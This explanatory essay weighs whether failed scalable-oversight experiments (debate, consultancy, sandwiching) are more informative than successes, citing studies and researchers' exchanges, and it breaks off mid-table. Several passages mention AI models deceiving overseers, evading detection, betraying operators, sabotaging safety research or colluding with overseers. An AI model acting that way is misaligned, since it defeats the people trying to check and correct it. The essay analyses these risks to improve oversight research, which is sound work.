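# Whether failed oversight experiments are more informative than successful ones

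## How oversight methods are tested and what counts as failure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably, even where they outperform their supervisors. Developers today shape a language model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When a system knows more than they do, they may reward answers that merely look right. Researchers have proposed several oversight protocols to deal with this. Each is a fixed procedure in which a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, uses AI help to evaluate a stronger system.

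Experiments on these protocols have produced mixed results, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them. Some think a protocol that fails on an easy task today is unlikely to work on a hard one in the future, while success on the easy task is only weak evidence that it will. Others think failures usually result from weak AI systems, untrained judges or a poor version of the protocol, and so are only weak evidence against the idea behind it. They disagree partly because people use "failure" to mean several quite different outcomes.

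### Testing without an answer key

Oversight methods are ultimately meant for the target setting, in which the system outperforms every available human expert and so nobody can grade its answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a catalogue of open problems, counts this among the basic obstacles to scalable oversight, because the tasks that need such oversight are by definition ones on which people struggle to evaluate performance.

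In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described a problem with testing oversight protocols. If developers had an independent source of truth for a question, they would train their models on it directly and would not need a protocol. Without such a source, nobody can measure whether the protocol gave the right answer. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. A present-day task like this, which stands in for the supervision of superhuman AI, is called an analogue task.

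A question with a known answer must meet other conditions to suit these experiments. Irving and Askell pointed out that the false answer must be plausible, because otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is. The judge must also have something to check. If two people see how a coin landed and argue about it before a third who did not, the argument cannot help the third person decide who is right. And the full proof of the right answer must be too long to write out within the limits of the exchange, because otherwise the experiment only tests whether the judge can read a proof. An unsuitable task can therefore produce a success or a failure that has little to do with the protocol.

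*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the design that later experimenters built on. It "sandwiches" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and looks for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot code might try to train a model to write short programs, with a version trained by software engineers as the reference. People who are fluent in English but barely know French might do the same for translation. This makes little commercial sense, because the experimenters choose not to use the best overseers they have, but it lets them practise for a time when no overseers are more capable than the model.

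Cotra also recognized that the design stops working once a model is better than all humans in a domain, because no more capable group can supply the reference. She started by assuming that techniques which had worked across several domains, and for people of several levels of ability, "stand a good chance of just continuing to work". She suggested partial checks, such as comparing a stock-picking model trained by assisted analysts with one trained on what the stocks did a year later. But generalizing from the analogue task to the target setting still requires some assumption of this kind, which sandwiching alone cannot confirm.

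### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has the longest experimental record of any oversight protocol. Two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks one. Each debater tries only to win. The hope, as Irving and Askell put it, is that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers, because the opponent is there to expose lies. The judge might then follow and check an argument that the judge could never have come up with.

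A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive judge, because its debates were about stories that the judge could not read. The paper also tests an expert judge with access to the full text. The difference between the two scores measures the expertise gap, which is the knowledge or skill that the overseen system has and the judge lacks.

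Direct question answering involves no AI, so measuring what the second debater adds requires a different comparison. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single adviser tries to convince the judge of one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person relies on one unreliable expert and cannot tell when the expert is wrong.

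Because of the even split between right and wrong answers, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, whereas a person who always believes an ordinary assistant that is right three times out of four scores 75%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore considered consultancy a weak baseline, so beating it is only an encouraging sign. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, in which a person typically decides whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

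Another comparison is double consultancy, in which the judge sees separate answers from two consultants who do not respond to each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it alongside the naive judge. This helps to separate the benefit of hearing a second consultant from the benefit of having the two argue.

### A worked example

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned Cotra's proposal into an experiment. It used a model that is now several generations old, and its scores don't show what assisted people can do today. The paper is still the best illustration of the method, because it describes the parts of a sandwiching test and reports enough figures to judge one result in several ways.

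A full sandwiching test has three parties. The non-experts understand the task but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of the knowledge and skill the task requires but does not reliably use them as people want. The experts stay out until the end because they could do the supervising themselves.

The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways of getting good performance from the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then check whether they were right. The outer loop repeats this cycle with revised protocols. It ends with a verdict on whether any protocol of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such protocols fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. Bowman and colleagues ultimately wanted a protocol that would let people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, since overseers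 in the target setting will have no experts to correct them.

Their own trial was simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with the assistant however they liked and then chose one of four answers. After each question they were shown the right answer, which real overseers would not be, but this seems to have taught them little (accuracy rose by 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work).

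The questions came from two existing sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes, too little time to read the whole story. The expertise gap was therefore mostly a lack of knowledge on MMLU and a lack of time on QuALITY.

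Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The published results exclude one participant per task who did so well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) that the model had little room to help. Excluding these two people follows from the logic of sandwiching, but it also makes a benefit easier to find, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged. With them included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, well above the figures below.

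| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Best model result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted people | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted people, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published expert estimates | 90 | 93.5 |

The protocol succeeded on two comparisons. People clearly beat their own unassisted scores, by 18.2 percentage points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. They also beat the best result the model achieved alone by just under 10 points on each task. The second comparison is more relevant to oversight because it means that people did more than copy the model.

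The size of that second gain depends on elicitation, which means getting a model or a person to perform a task as well as they can. When Bowman and colleagues just asked the model for an answer, it scored 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY. It reached the figures in the table only when they had it reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that a separate scoring model rated highest. If they had only asked for an answer, the assisted people's advantage would have looked nearly twice as large.

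The same participants scored 14.6 points below the experts on MMLU and 16.7 points below them on QuALITY, which is a failure if the goal is supervision as good as an expert's. The researchers set another standard in the QuALITY instructions, where they told participants that they wanted to know whether people could get 80 or 90% of the questions right. The four participants' combined vote, weighted by confidence, met that standard, but the average participant did not.

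The shortfall is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the expert figures are also questionable. The 90% for MMLU is the test makers' estimate of what a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from readers with no time limit. Bowman and colleagues called the results encouraging but did not think they justified relying on plain chat to oversee more capable systems. A later reanalysis traced part of the benefit to information that the participants had and the model lacked.

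### Four outcomes that go by the name of failure

The most common complaint about a protocol is that it made no detectable difference. This is the only one of the four outcomes here that is a null result, meaning that the experiment detects no advantage of the protocol over its baseline. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports no overall advantage from giving people simple forms of help in checking a model's answers. In one of its two studies, however, reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong. Oversight matters most on those questions, but the overall figure does not show the improvement.

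A null result can also occur when a protocol has a real benefit but the experiment is too small to detect it. Suppose judges give one verdict on each of 200 different questions, 100 with the protocol and 100 without it. If accuracy is around 75%, chance alone will often produce a difference of six points, so a true gain of five points would usually go undetected.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions from human judges, who answered both before and after the exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, with a p-value of .028 (the probability of a difference at least that large if debate had no effect). With consultancy it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with a p-value of 1.0. When the researchers tested debate with a final question on a related subject, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%,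 again with a p-value of 1.0. Carro and colleagues describe this last rise as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but by the usual statistical standard it is as much a null result as the consultancy figure.

A protocol may instead produce a clear gain and still leave judges short of experts, as happened with the assisted participants on MMLU and QuALITY. This differs from a null result because the protocol did help, but the gain may be too small for the intended use. Bowman and colleagues ruled out high-stakes use of their protocol partly for this reason.

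A protocol that leads judges to wrong answers is more worrying, and this can happen even while average accuracy goes up. In the 2022 experiment, the combined vote expressed the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions and 89 of the QuALITY questions, but it was right on only 81% and 88% of them, respectively. Bowman and colleagues also sometimes saw participants accept false claims from the model because they sounded plausible. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who did their own online research became more confident in the system's answers, including the incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy believed the consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training on such verdicts would risk strengthening the consultant's mistakes. Each of these results is evidence that judges trust answers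 they should reject, so none of them is a null result.

Finally, a protocol may perform worse as the overseen system gets stronger. Testing this requires results from systems of different strengths, so the 2022 experiment, which used a single model, cannot detect it. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the advisers and found that as advisers became more persuasive, judges became less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested protocols in four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in their results debate had the highest success rate at a fixed difference in strength, but every protocol's rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Such a decline is a detected trend, not a null result, and it can occur even in a protocol that beats its baseline in every comparison. It is also the failure most directly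 relevant to the target setting, where the difference in strength may be larger than any that experimenters can now arrange.

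## The case that failure is strong evidence and success is weak

The argument for giving failures more weight than successes runs as follows:

1. An analogue task is easier for a protocol than the target setting.
2. A protocol that can handle the harder case can also handle the easier one.
3. A protocol that fails on the analogue task therefore probably cannot handle the target setting.
4. A protocol that succeeds on the analogue task may still fail in the target setting, because nothing in steps 1 and 2 rules this out.

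A bridge that collapses under a car will not carry a truck, but supporting a car doesn't prove that a bridge can carry a truck. Taken strictly, the first two steps would make a single failure decisive. But real experiments are noisy, and a small sample can make a good protocol look bad, so step 3 includes the word "probably". A success still shows that the protocol works at least under easy conditions, which is informative if people had seriously doubted it.

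Researchers tend to defend one half of this argument at a time. Most explicit statements are about the limits of success as evidence, and the people who made them may not have thought failures deserve extra weight.

### What makes an analogue task easier

The most obvious difference is the size of the expertise gap. Experimenters today usually create a gap artificially, by hiding a story from the judge or using a smaller model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the AI systems in their debates were far from superhuman in many respects. They did not know whether people could follow and judge the arguments of superhuman systems.

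A wider capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees can make oversight much harder. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues modelled how the overseer's chance of success changes with this gap, which they measured in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. We could not infer from success across a much narrower gap which of these rates to expect, or whether to expect a worse one.

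Analogue tasks also tend to be short and self-contained. When a judge chooses between two answers about a story, all the relevant evidence is in one document, even if someone else has to point it out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a much messier case, in which AI agents do alignment research and may misjudge what their results imply about safety. People's approval of such work does not show that it is correct, so the paper considers training agents on easier tasks and relying on the training to generalize. Sandwiching experiments rely on similar generalization.

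Experimenters also have an answer key, so they can tell when a protocol has failed, change it and try again. In a 2021 comment on a draft of Cotra's sandwiching proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought researchers could usefully test whether a method stopped a system from fooling gullible people, with less gullible people checking the result. But he added that they should not try too many times or use too capable a system.

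Repeated attempts make a lucky success more likely. Suppose a useless protocol has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If researchers try 20 useless variants with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A success is therefore weaker evidence when it follows many unreported failures. Trial and error is also much riskier in the target setting. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that developers who rely on an overly optimistic safety assessment could deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error.

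Finally, the models in most of these experiments are not trying to defeat the test on their own initiative. A debater argues for the wrong answer because the experimenters told it to. Experimenters can make the test harder by rewarding a model for fooling the weak overseer, but they still choose the reward and can measure how well the model does.

Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher who commented on Cotra's draft, thought this difference could be decisive, though he was discussing tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, not debate. He expected a good overseer to cope with a training process that happened to favour misleading behaviour, because the process is not very clever, but not with a model that was trying to deceive it. If he is right, a protocol could pass every test with cooperative models and still fail against an uncooperative one.

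### Why success might not carry over

In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky contrasted AI safety with car safety. Crash tests give car makers a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road. If a test goes badly, they can try another design, and if it goes well, the car is probably safe. Karnofsky argued that a good result is much less reassuring in AI safety. Suppose researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. They cannot tell from the number of deceptions they catch whether the model has become more honest, better at deception, or better at predicting when it would get caught.

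He also compared research on today's models to medical research limited to lab mice, which is informative only up to a point. He expected this particular problem to be temporary because researchers would eventually have more human-like systems to study, though perhaps only briefly before companies used them widely. His essay is about safety tests in general, and he did not claim that a bad result would be decisive.

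Mikhail Samin made a narrower argument in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to an essay which argued that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Samin had already expected systems below human level to be able to oversee one another, so seeing them do it gave him little evidence about whether they could oversee superhuman systems. He pictured a fuzzy threshold around human level, above which the methods that had worked so far would stop working. People who believe in such a threshold and people who don't both predict success below it, so success there cannot settle their disagreement.

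This is a good argument against treating early successes as proof, but it depends on there being a threshold. If oversight instead gets harder gradually, researchers can test it at increasingly wide capability gaps and learn something about the next gap from each test. A commenter on Samin's post also pointed out that checking work is often easier than producing it, and gave peer review of alignment research as an example. That would let a weaker overseer keep up for longer, though the comment doesn't show how much longer.

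Many in this field hope to use each generation to oversee the next, which Engels and colleagues describe as a key idea behind scalable oversight. This makes small-gap experiments more relevant, because every step in the chain could have a small gap. But errors can accumulate. If each step independently had a 95% chance of working, all ten steps in a chain would work only about 60% of the time. An experiment on the first step also cannot establish that the tenth has the same chance of working.

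*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a different kind of break, which comes when an AI first has a real opportunity to betray the people running it. The page says this environment "differs fundamentally from any lab setting", and points out that theories about complicated systems often fail on their first try in new conditions. A wider expertise gap in the laboratory would not remove this difference, because the model would still lack a real opportunity to betray anyone.

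Yudkowsky's comments on Cotra's draft are more useful for judging a particular experiment. He thought her hope that successful techniques would keep working needed very careful hedging. The AI in the experiment might have been too weak to model human psychology in detail, or the researchers might have optimized it far less than the eventual system would be. Conditions might also change once a smarter system had begun to change the world around it. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that had held during the experiment and might have been necessary for its success. Readers could then work out where the result should stop applying, instead of discounting every success by the same amount.

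Hubinger also cautioned that success can come from work that applies only to the chosen task. He compared this to building a system to play Go, which teaches researchers a lot about AI if they use general methods but very little if they rely on techniques specific to Go. Similarly, we may learn little about overseeing anything else from a protocol that gives good medical answers after a lot of work on medical questions.

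Neither Yudkowsky nor Cotra said that a failed sandwiching experiment would count heavily against a method. Yudkowsky did agree with Cotra that it would be good to run into serious problems while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm. That is a reason to want early failures, but it doesn't settle how much any one failure should change our minds.

### When the analogue task is harder

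The clearest statement about failure came from Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate. He was responding to an experiment in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022). Bowman's group gave human judges arguments for and against each answer to a QuALITY question, with pointers to key quotes in the story. Under a time limit, the judges answered no more accurately with the arguments than without them, though the quotes helped a little. Weak AI debaters could not explain this result, because skilled people with good incentives had written the arguments.

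Christiano welcomed this as a starting point for testing more sophisticated protocols. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, so if they failed, he wrote, it would be a "pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. Bowman himself treated the one-turn result as only a very slight reason to think that debate would be difficult to use in practice.

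The one-turn experiment shows what is wrong with step 1 of the argument. The judges had little time, and the debaters could not answer each other. The questions themselves were not especially hard, since readers with no time limit get most of them right. A developer supervising a powerful system could relax both restrictions. In these respects the analogue task was harder than the real one needs to be, so failing it is not the same as failing an easier version of the real task.

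Bowman's group then added a round of counterarguments and again got a negative result. This probably didn't meet Christiano's condition, because two turns are only one more than the original experiment had, and he had said that the debates might need to become pretty complicated. But this condition makes his prediction hard to test. If people can always blame a failure on too few turns, they never have to make the update. A firmer prediction would specify in advance how many turns, how much time and how much judge training should be enough.

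In a later human experiment with longer debates about stories, however, debate significantly outperformed consultancy. Julian Michael described this result in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* and took it as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough, though he noted that the experiment covered only one domain.

An experiment can also be easier than the target setting in one respect and harder in another, so it can't always be placed on a single scale of difficulty. Kenton and colleagues used models that their developers had trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers and so made the judge's task easier. But the judges were also models, and their training had probably prepared them better for answering questions directly than for judging debates, which may have made the task harder.

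The argument can survive this, but we must first identify what caused the failure and ask whether the same obstacle would be at least as serious in the target setting. If it would be, and a stronger system would not help overcome it, the failure is good evidence that the protocol will fail there too. If the obstacle is a hurried judge, the failure is much weaker evidence, because developers can give the judge more time. Likewise, a protocol's success deserves more weight if it came despite a handicap the protocol would not face in real use, because the test was harder in that respect.

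Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about long texts, described a more lasting kind of obstacle in the comments on Bowman's post. Sometimes the evidence for an answer is spread over many quotes that each support it only weakly. These quotes can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but an honest debater has to estimate how much each one adds and show that they are not just repeating the same evidence.

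*Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies a closely related problem in overseeing AI alignment research, where debate and other existing protocols may not work because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. Giving judges more time would not in itself provide one. If this problem caused a debate about a short story to fail, we would have reason to expect trouble when the same protocol was used on research results. But the debate's overall score would not be enough to identify the cause, because a hurried judge could produce the same score.

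### Whether apparent success breeds overconfidence

Some critics worry less about what a success proves than about how people will respond to it. One, commenting on a post by Kenton and colleagues about their debate experiments, thought that debate research, before producing an approach that really worked, was likely to produce one that seemed to work but failed catastrophically. Removing some of the ways a system can fail reduces risk, but if it makes developers too confident, they may take risks they would otherwise have avoided, an effect called risk compensation.

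Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the experiments, replied that the argument seemed to count against almost any alignment work. He argued that removing some failures should reduce the chance of disaster unless there was a specific reason to expect the added risk-taking to outweigh the benefit. He pointed out that other safety fields had mostly reduced risk without worrying much about risk compensation. He doubted, for example, that people had spent much time on it when deciding whether to put seat belts in cars.

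The critic answered that cars are a poor guide to AI because developers can build AI without understanding it, each new generation may be able to do qualitatively different things, and a single failure may be impossible to recover from. The critic was mainly concerned about people who are only somewhat overconfident, since debate might persuade intelligent, well-informed and fairly careful engineers that it was safe when it was not.

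The critic also counted failing to push for stronger safety measures as added risk. Shah considered this a separate argument, about what developers give up when they settle for weaker measures. He doubted that the stronger measures were feasible, so he didn't see this argument as a big reason to stop the current work. He accepted that risk compensation could make safety research harmful overall, but did not think the effect was large enough to change which research to do.

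Shah's argument supports doing the research better than it supports relying on the results. A seat belt protects the driver in a crash even if people have overestimated it. But a developer may decide that a system is safe to use because of an oversight protocol, and then overestimating the protocol leads directly to a bad decision. Acting on a false success could therefore do far more harm than abandoning a good protocol after a false failure, so developers should demand more evidence before they rely on a protocol. This difference in harm doesn't make a successful experiment weaker evidence that the protocol works.

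How much more informative failure is than success depends partly on what researchers want the protocol to do. Shah said he usually thought about making debate work until AI made human researchers obsolete, rather than all the way to superintelligence. That goal is closer to present experiments, so success on an analogue task is stronger evidence that debate can meet it.

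## The case that failure is weak evidence and success deserves more weight

A failed experiment counts heavily against a protocol only if it was a fair test, and a fair test of debate must meet several conditions. The debaters must be able to find and explain the best evidence. The judges must be competent and care about getting the answer right. The debate must have enough turns, and the judges must have enough time. The questions must have one defensible answer, and the sample must be large enough to reveal a realistic benefit. If judges do no better with debate than without it, the idea behind debate may still be sound, because the experiment may have failed to meet any of these conditions.

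An experiment can be unreliable even when each condition it depends on is fairly reliable. Suppose it depends on six independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. All six will hold only about 53% of the time. If one broken condition is enough to hide a good protocol's benefit, the protocol will fail nearly half its tests.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

Philosophers call the general form of this problem the Duhem–Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early 20th century that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with other theories and assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one. The American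 philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

Astronomers faced this problem when Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also drifted in a way the theory didn't predict, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Blaming an assumption was as reasonable as it had been with Uranus, but Vulcan didn't exist. The fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein later explained the drift with general relativity.

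Successes can be ambiguous too, because the same evidence can support several theories. Debate might help judges because the debaters expose each other's lies, or just because two debaters show the judge more of the story than one consultant would. Michael and colleagues guarded against the second explanation by letting the consultant write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater. The Duhem–Quine thesis is therefore a reason to be careful with both kinds of result. To conclude that failures are less informative, we also need a reason to think they have more alternative explanations than successes do.

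There is a decent reason to give successful experiments more weight than failed ones. Tired judges, missed quotes and confusing questions usually make a difference between two conditions harder to see and rarely create one. Luck and selective reporting are the main exceptions, but researchers can reduce both by repeating experiments and publishing their failures.

### How researchers read their own results

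Bowman made only a "very slight update" from the one-turn result, which he considered too small to change anyone's view of debate unless they were interested in that exact, very constrained use of it.

Bowman's group had already ruled out weak AI debaters as an explanation by having people write the arguments. When a commenter suggested that a question with good arguments for several answers must be a bad question, Bowman replied that readers with no time limit answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

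The format and the judges remained possible causes. Bowman thought one-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, and his judges were too rushed for that. He expected several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence the debate. After a round of counterarguments didn't help either, his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. They planned to try a wider range of settings and abandon unpromising ones quickly.

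Bowman's claim was modest, which made it easier for him to stay optimistic. He already accepted that debate would fail to reach the right conclusion in some important cases. He wanted to know whether there were large families of questions on which it usually worked, and whether it would otherwise end in a draw instead of a wrong answer. A failure on one task is weak evidence against a claim like this.

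Beth Barnes's debates about long texts had also failed. She thought this was because her debaters often disagreed about what a passage implied, and because people cannot always tell what in a text has convinced them, so the debaters could not put their real reasons into the debate. She guessed that Bowman's debates, also about long texts, had failed because they were too short. If she was right, the two failures had different causes and needed different fixes.

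In a human experiment by Julian Michael's team, debate had an advantage over consultancy. One reader thought the advantage was so small that the paper was really reporting a negative result. Michael said he considered the result positive and gave several reasons why an experiment like this could miss a real benefit.

Each debate took about two hours of people's time, in addition to the work of training and supervising participants, so the sample was bound to be small. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with consultancy and 80% with debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,100 verdicts in each condition, and the debates alone would take about 2,200 hours. If debate raised accuracy to 85%, they would need only about 250 verdicts per condition, but that would still mean 500 hours of debates.

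The expertise gap was also small. Michael expected debate to help more when the debaters know much more than the judge, but his judges only lacked knowledge of a story that takes about half an hour to read. A larger gap would have been hard to arrange because the researchers needed a new gap for every question, since a judge who has heard one debate about a story knows something about it before the next.

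Michael also considered consultancy a reasonably strong baseline. His judges could question the consultant about the evidence for as long as they liked, with a small score penalty, which made it hard for a dishonest consultant to mislead them. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy weak compared with an ordinary assistant, but they and Michael can both be right. Consultancy may be a poor substitute for ordinary use and still be hard to beat when a skilled person asks the questions.

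Finally, people made avoidable mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate too early. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Judge training and stronger debaters should reduce these errors. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would probably obscure it better. Michael added that his two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. He acknowledged that this was a small number, and judges chosen after the scores are known will look better than they are.

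The paper also contains a null result, in which debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people do, or that their instructions to it needed more work. The first explanation is more credible than most excuses for a null result because there is separate evidence for it. Michael thought anyone who read the transcripts would immediately see how much worse GPT-4 was at the task, regardless of the judges' scores.

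### Success under a handicap

The conditions that excuse a failed experiment can also make a successful one more impressive. A small expertise gap, a capable baseline and careless mistakes all make it harder for debate to show an advantage. Debate between people showed one anyway, so we might expect a larger advantage under better conditions. A small sample also makes a real benefit easy to miss, but it doesn't make an apparent benefit more convincing, and small studies that find a clear effect often exaggerate its size.

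Bowman and colleagues applied this reasoning to their 2022 sandwiching experiment. Participants could only talk to the model, whereas the full design also lets them retrain it. They acknowledged that this restriction "rules out many potentially viable oversight strategies", but thought a success under it would be nearly as strong evidence as a success in the full design.

Success is stronger evidence than failure because the full design tests whether non-experts have any way to get reliable work out of the model. If they can do it by conversation alone, they have shown that a way exists. They could then probably use the answers from those conversations to train the model to behave better without help, provided they had enough conversations and a large enough model. If conversation fails, however, retraining or a more elaborate protocol might still work, and the failure reveals very little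 about whether they would.

The argument is sound, but its scope is limited. Bowman and colleagues were describing participants who could reliably and confidently get the desired behaviour. Their own participants improved a great deal but were sometimes confidently wrong, so the experiment was only a partial success. The researchers also limited the claim to the task they studied and to models of similar ability. Participants were at a disadvantage compared with the full sandwiching design because they couldn't retrain the model, but succeeding despite that disadvantage doesn't make success in the target setting more likely if the main difficulty there is that the model knows far more than anyone.

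An experiment can also include advantages that offset its handicaps. The 2022 participants answered all the assisted questions first, so any general improvement with practice would have raised their unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful. But they saw the right answer after every question, so they did not have to work out for themselves when a method had become reliable enough to use. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had already had some training on them. We cannot tell from the restriction on retraining alone whether the test as a whole was unusually hard.

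Debate has a built-in handicap that matters for the target setting, because one debater must make the best possible case for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that even a normally helpful model will therefore act like a capable, misaligned one, which makes the test especially difficult and realistic for its overseers. A judge who succeeds has reached the right answer despite deliberate attempts to mislead, though only from a debater that was following instructions.

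An unexpected success also needs checking before we give it extra weight. A handicap lowers a good protocol's chance of passing but not a useless protocol's chance of passing by luck, so if even a good protocol was unlikely to pass, a lone success may well be a fluke. Once other researchers have repeated the success, the handicap becomes a good reason to expect better results without it.

### Supervising one generation with the last

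If developers use each generation of AI to oversee the next, the capability gap between the two may always be small, so successful experiments across a small gap deserve more weight. Researchers debated this plan in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

Hubinger thought current models were mostly well aligned. He remained worried because people could still check the models' work by reading it, so developers had not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. On this view, good behaviour so far is weak evidence that oversight will work later.

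Adrià Garriga-Alonso disagreed. He had already suggested using each aligned model to help supervise and align its successor in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (posted as agarriga). In his reply to Hubinger, he added that the successor would be less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so developers could give it good values early and then try to preserve them. He compared the plan to mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. His first case was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which both he and Hubinger considered well aligned. To support the step from one model to the next, he cited the 2022 sandwiching experiment, which he thought had "worked wonderfully".

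But Garriga-Alonso's argument, though a good reason to take successes more seriously, doesn't justify discounting failures. If the plan makes success across a small gap more relevant, it makes failure across that gap more relevant too. If one model cannot supervise a slightly stronger one in a well-run experiment, the plan may well fail at its first step.

The 2022 experiment is also weak evidence for the step Garriga-Alonso needed. The participants had no trusted, weaker AI to help them. They questioned the same unreliable model whose knowledge they were trying to use, and nobody trained a successor. Garriga-Alonso later accepted that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models or use two models of different strength. He wondered whether Claude 3 Opus could now serve as the weaker one.

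Hubinger replied that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but he had two main doubts. AI capabilities were growing exponentially, so he expected the gap between one model and the next to widen. He also worried that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself instead of with people. A small gap would not help if the overseer were untrustworthy. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to find alignment problems, so the plan was far from replacing them.

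Another commenter questioned whether the gap was growing, since the answer depends on how we measure it. Suppose the longest task that models can usually complete grows from one hour to two and then to four. The second increase is twice as large in hours, but both are doublings. The commenter preferred measures similar to chess ratings, on which progress looked roughly steady. They also suggested that when a new model can handle tasks twice as long, the previous model could attempt the same tasks if someone split each one in two. Hubinger was not sure that people could always split tasks this way, particularly when the task is overseeing a smarter system.

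Neither measure shows how quickly oversight gets harder. Researchers would have to test oversight on several successive pairs of models and see whether the success rate falls. They would also need to include overseers that might cooperate with the model they are supposed to check, because tests with only honest overseers would miss Hubinger's second concern.

Despite his doubts, Hubinger expects to rely on successful tests. He thinks the strongest evidence for a training method will eventually have to come from trying it on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what to look for. He would then generalize from these to models that nobody can reliably check. He and Garriga-Alonso therefore disagree about which successes are close enough to the real problem.

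### What would count against a protocol

One objection to this argument is that it makes oversight protocols impossible to refute. Christiano's prediction about longer debates was hard to test because defenders of debate could always blame a failure on too few turns, and they could use every other condition of a fair test as a similar excuse. Quine observed that people can hold on to any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not consider every such change reasonable.

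Defenders can avoid this by deciding what a fair test requires before they see its result. Most of the usual excuses allow a check that doesn't depend on whether debate beat its baseline:

| Possible excuse | Check to agree on in advance |
|---|---|
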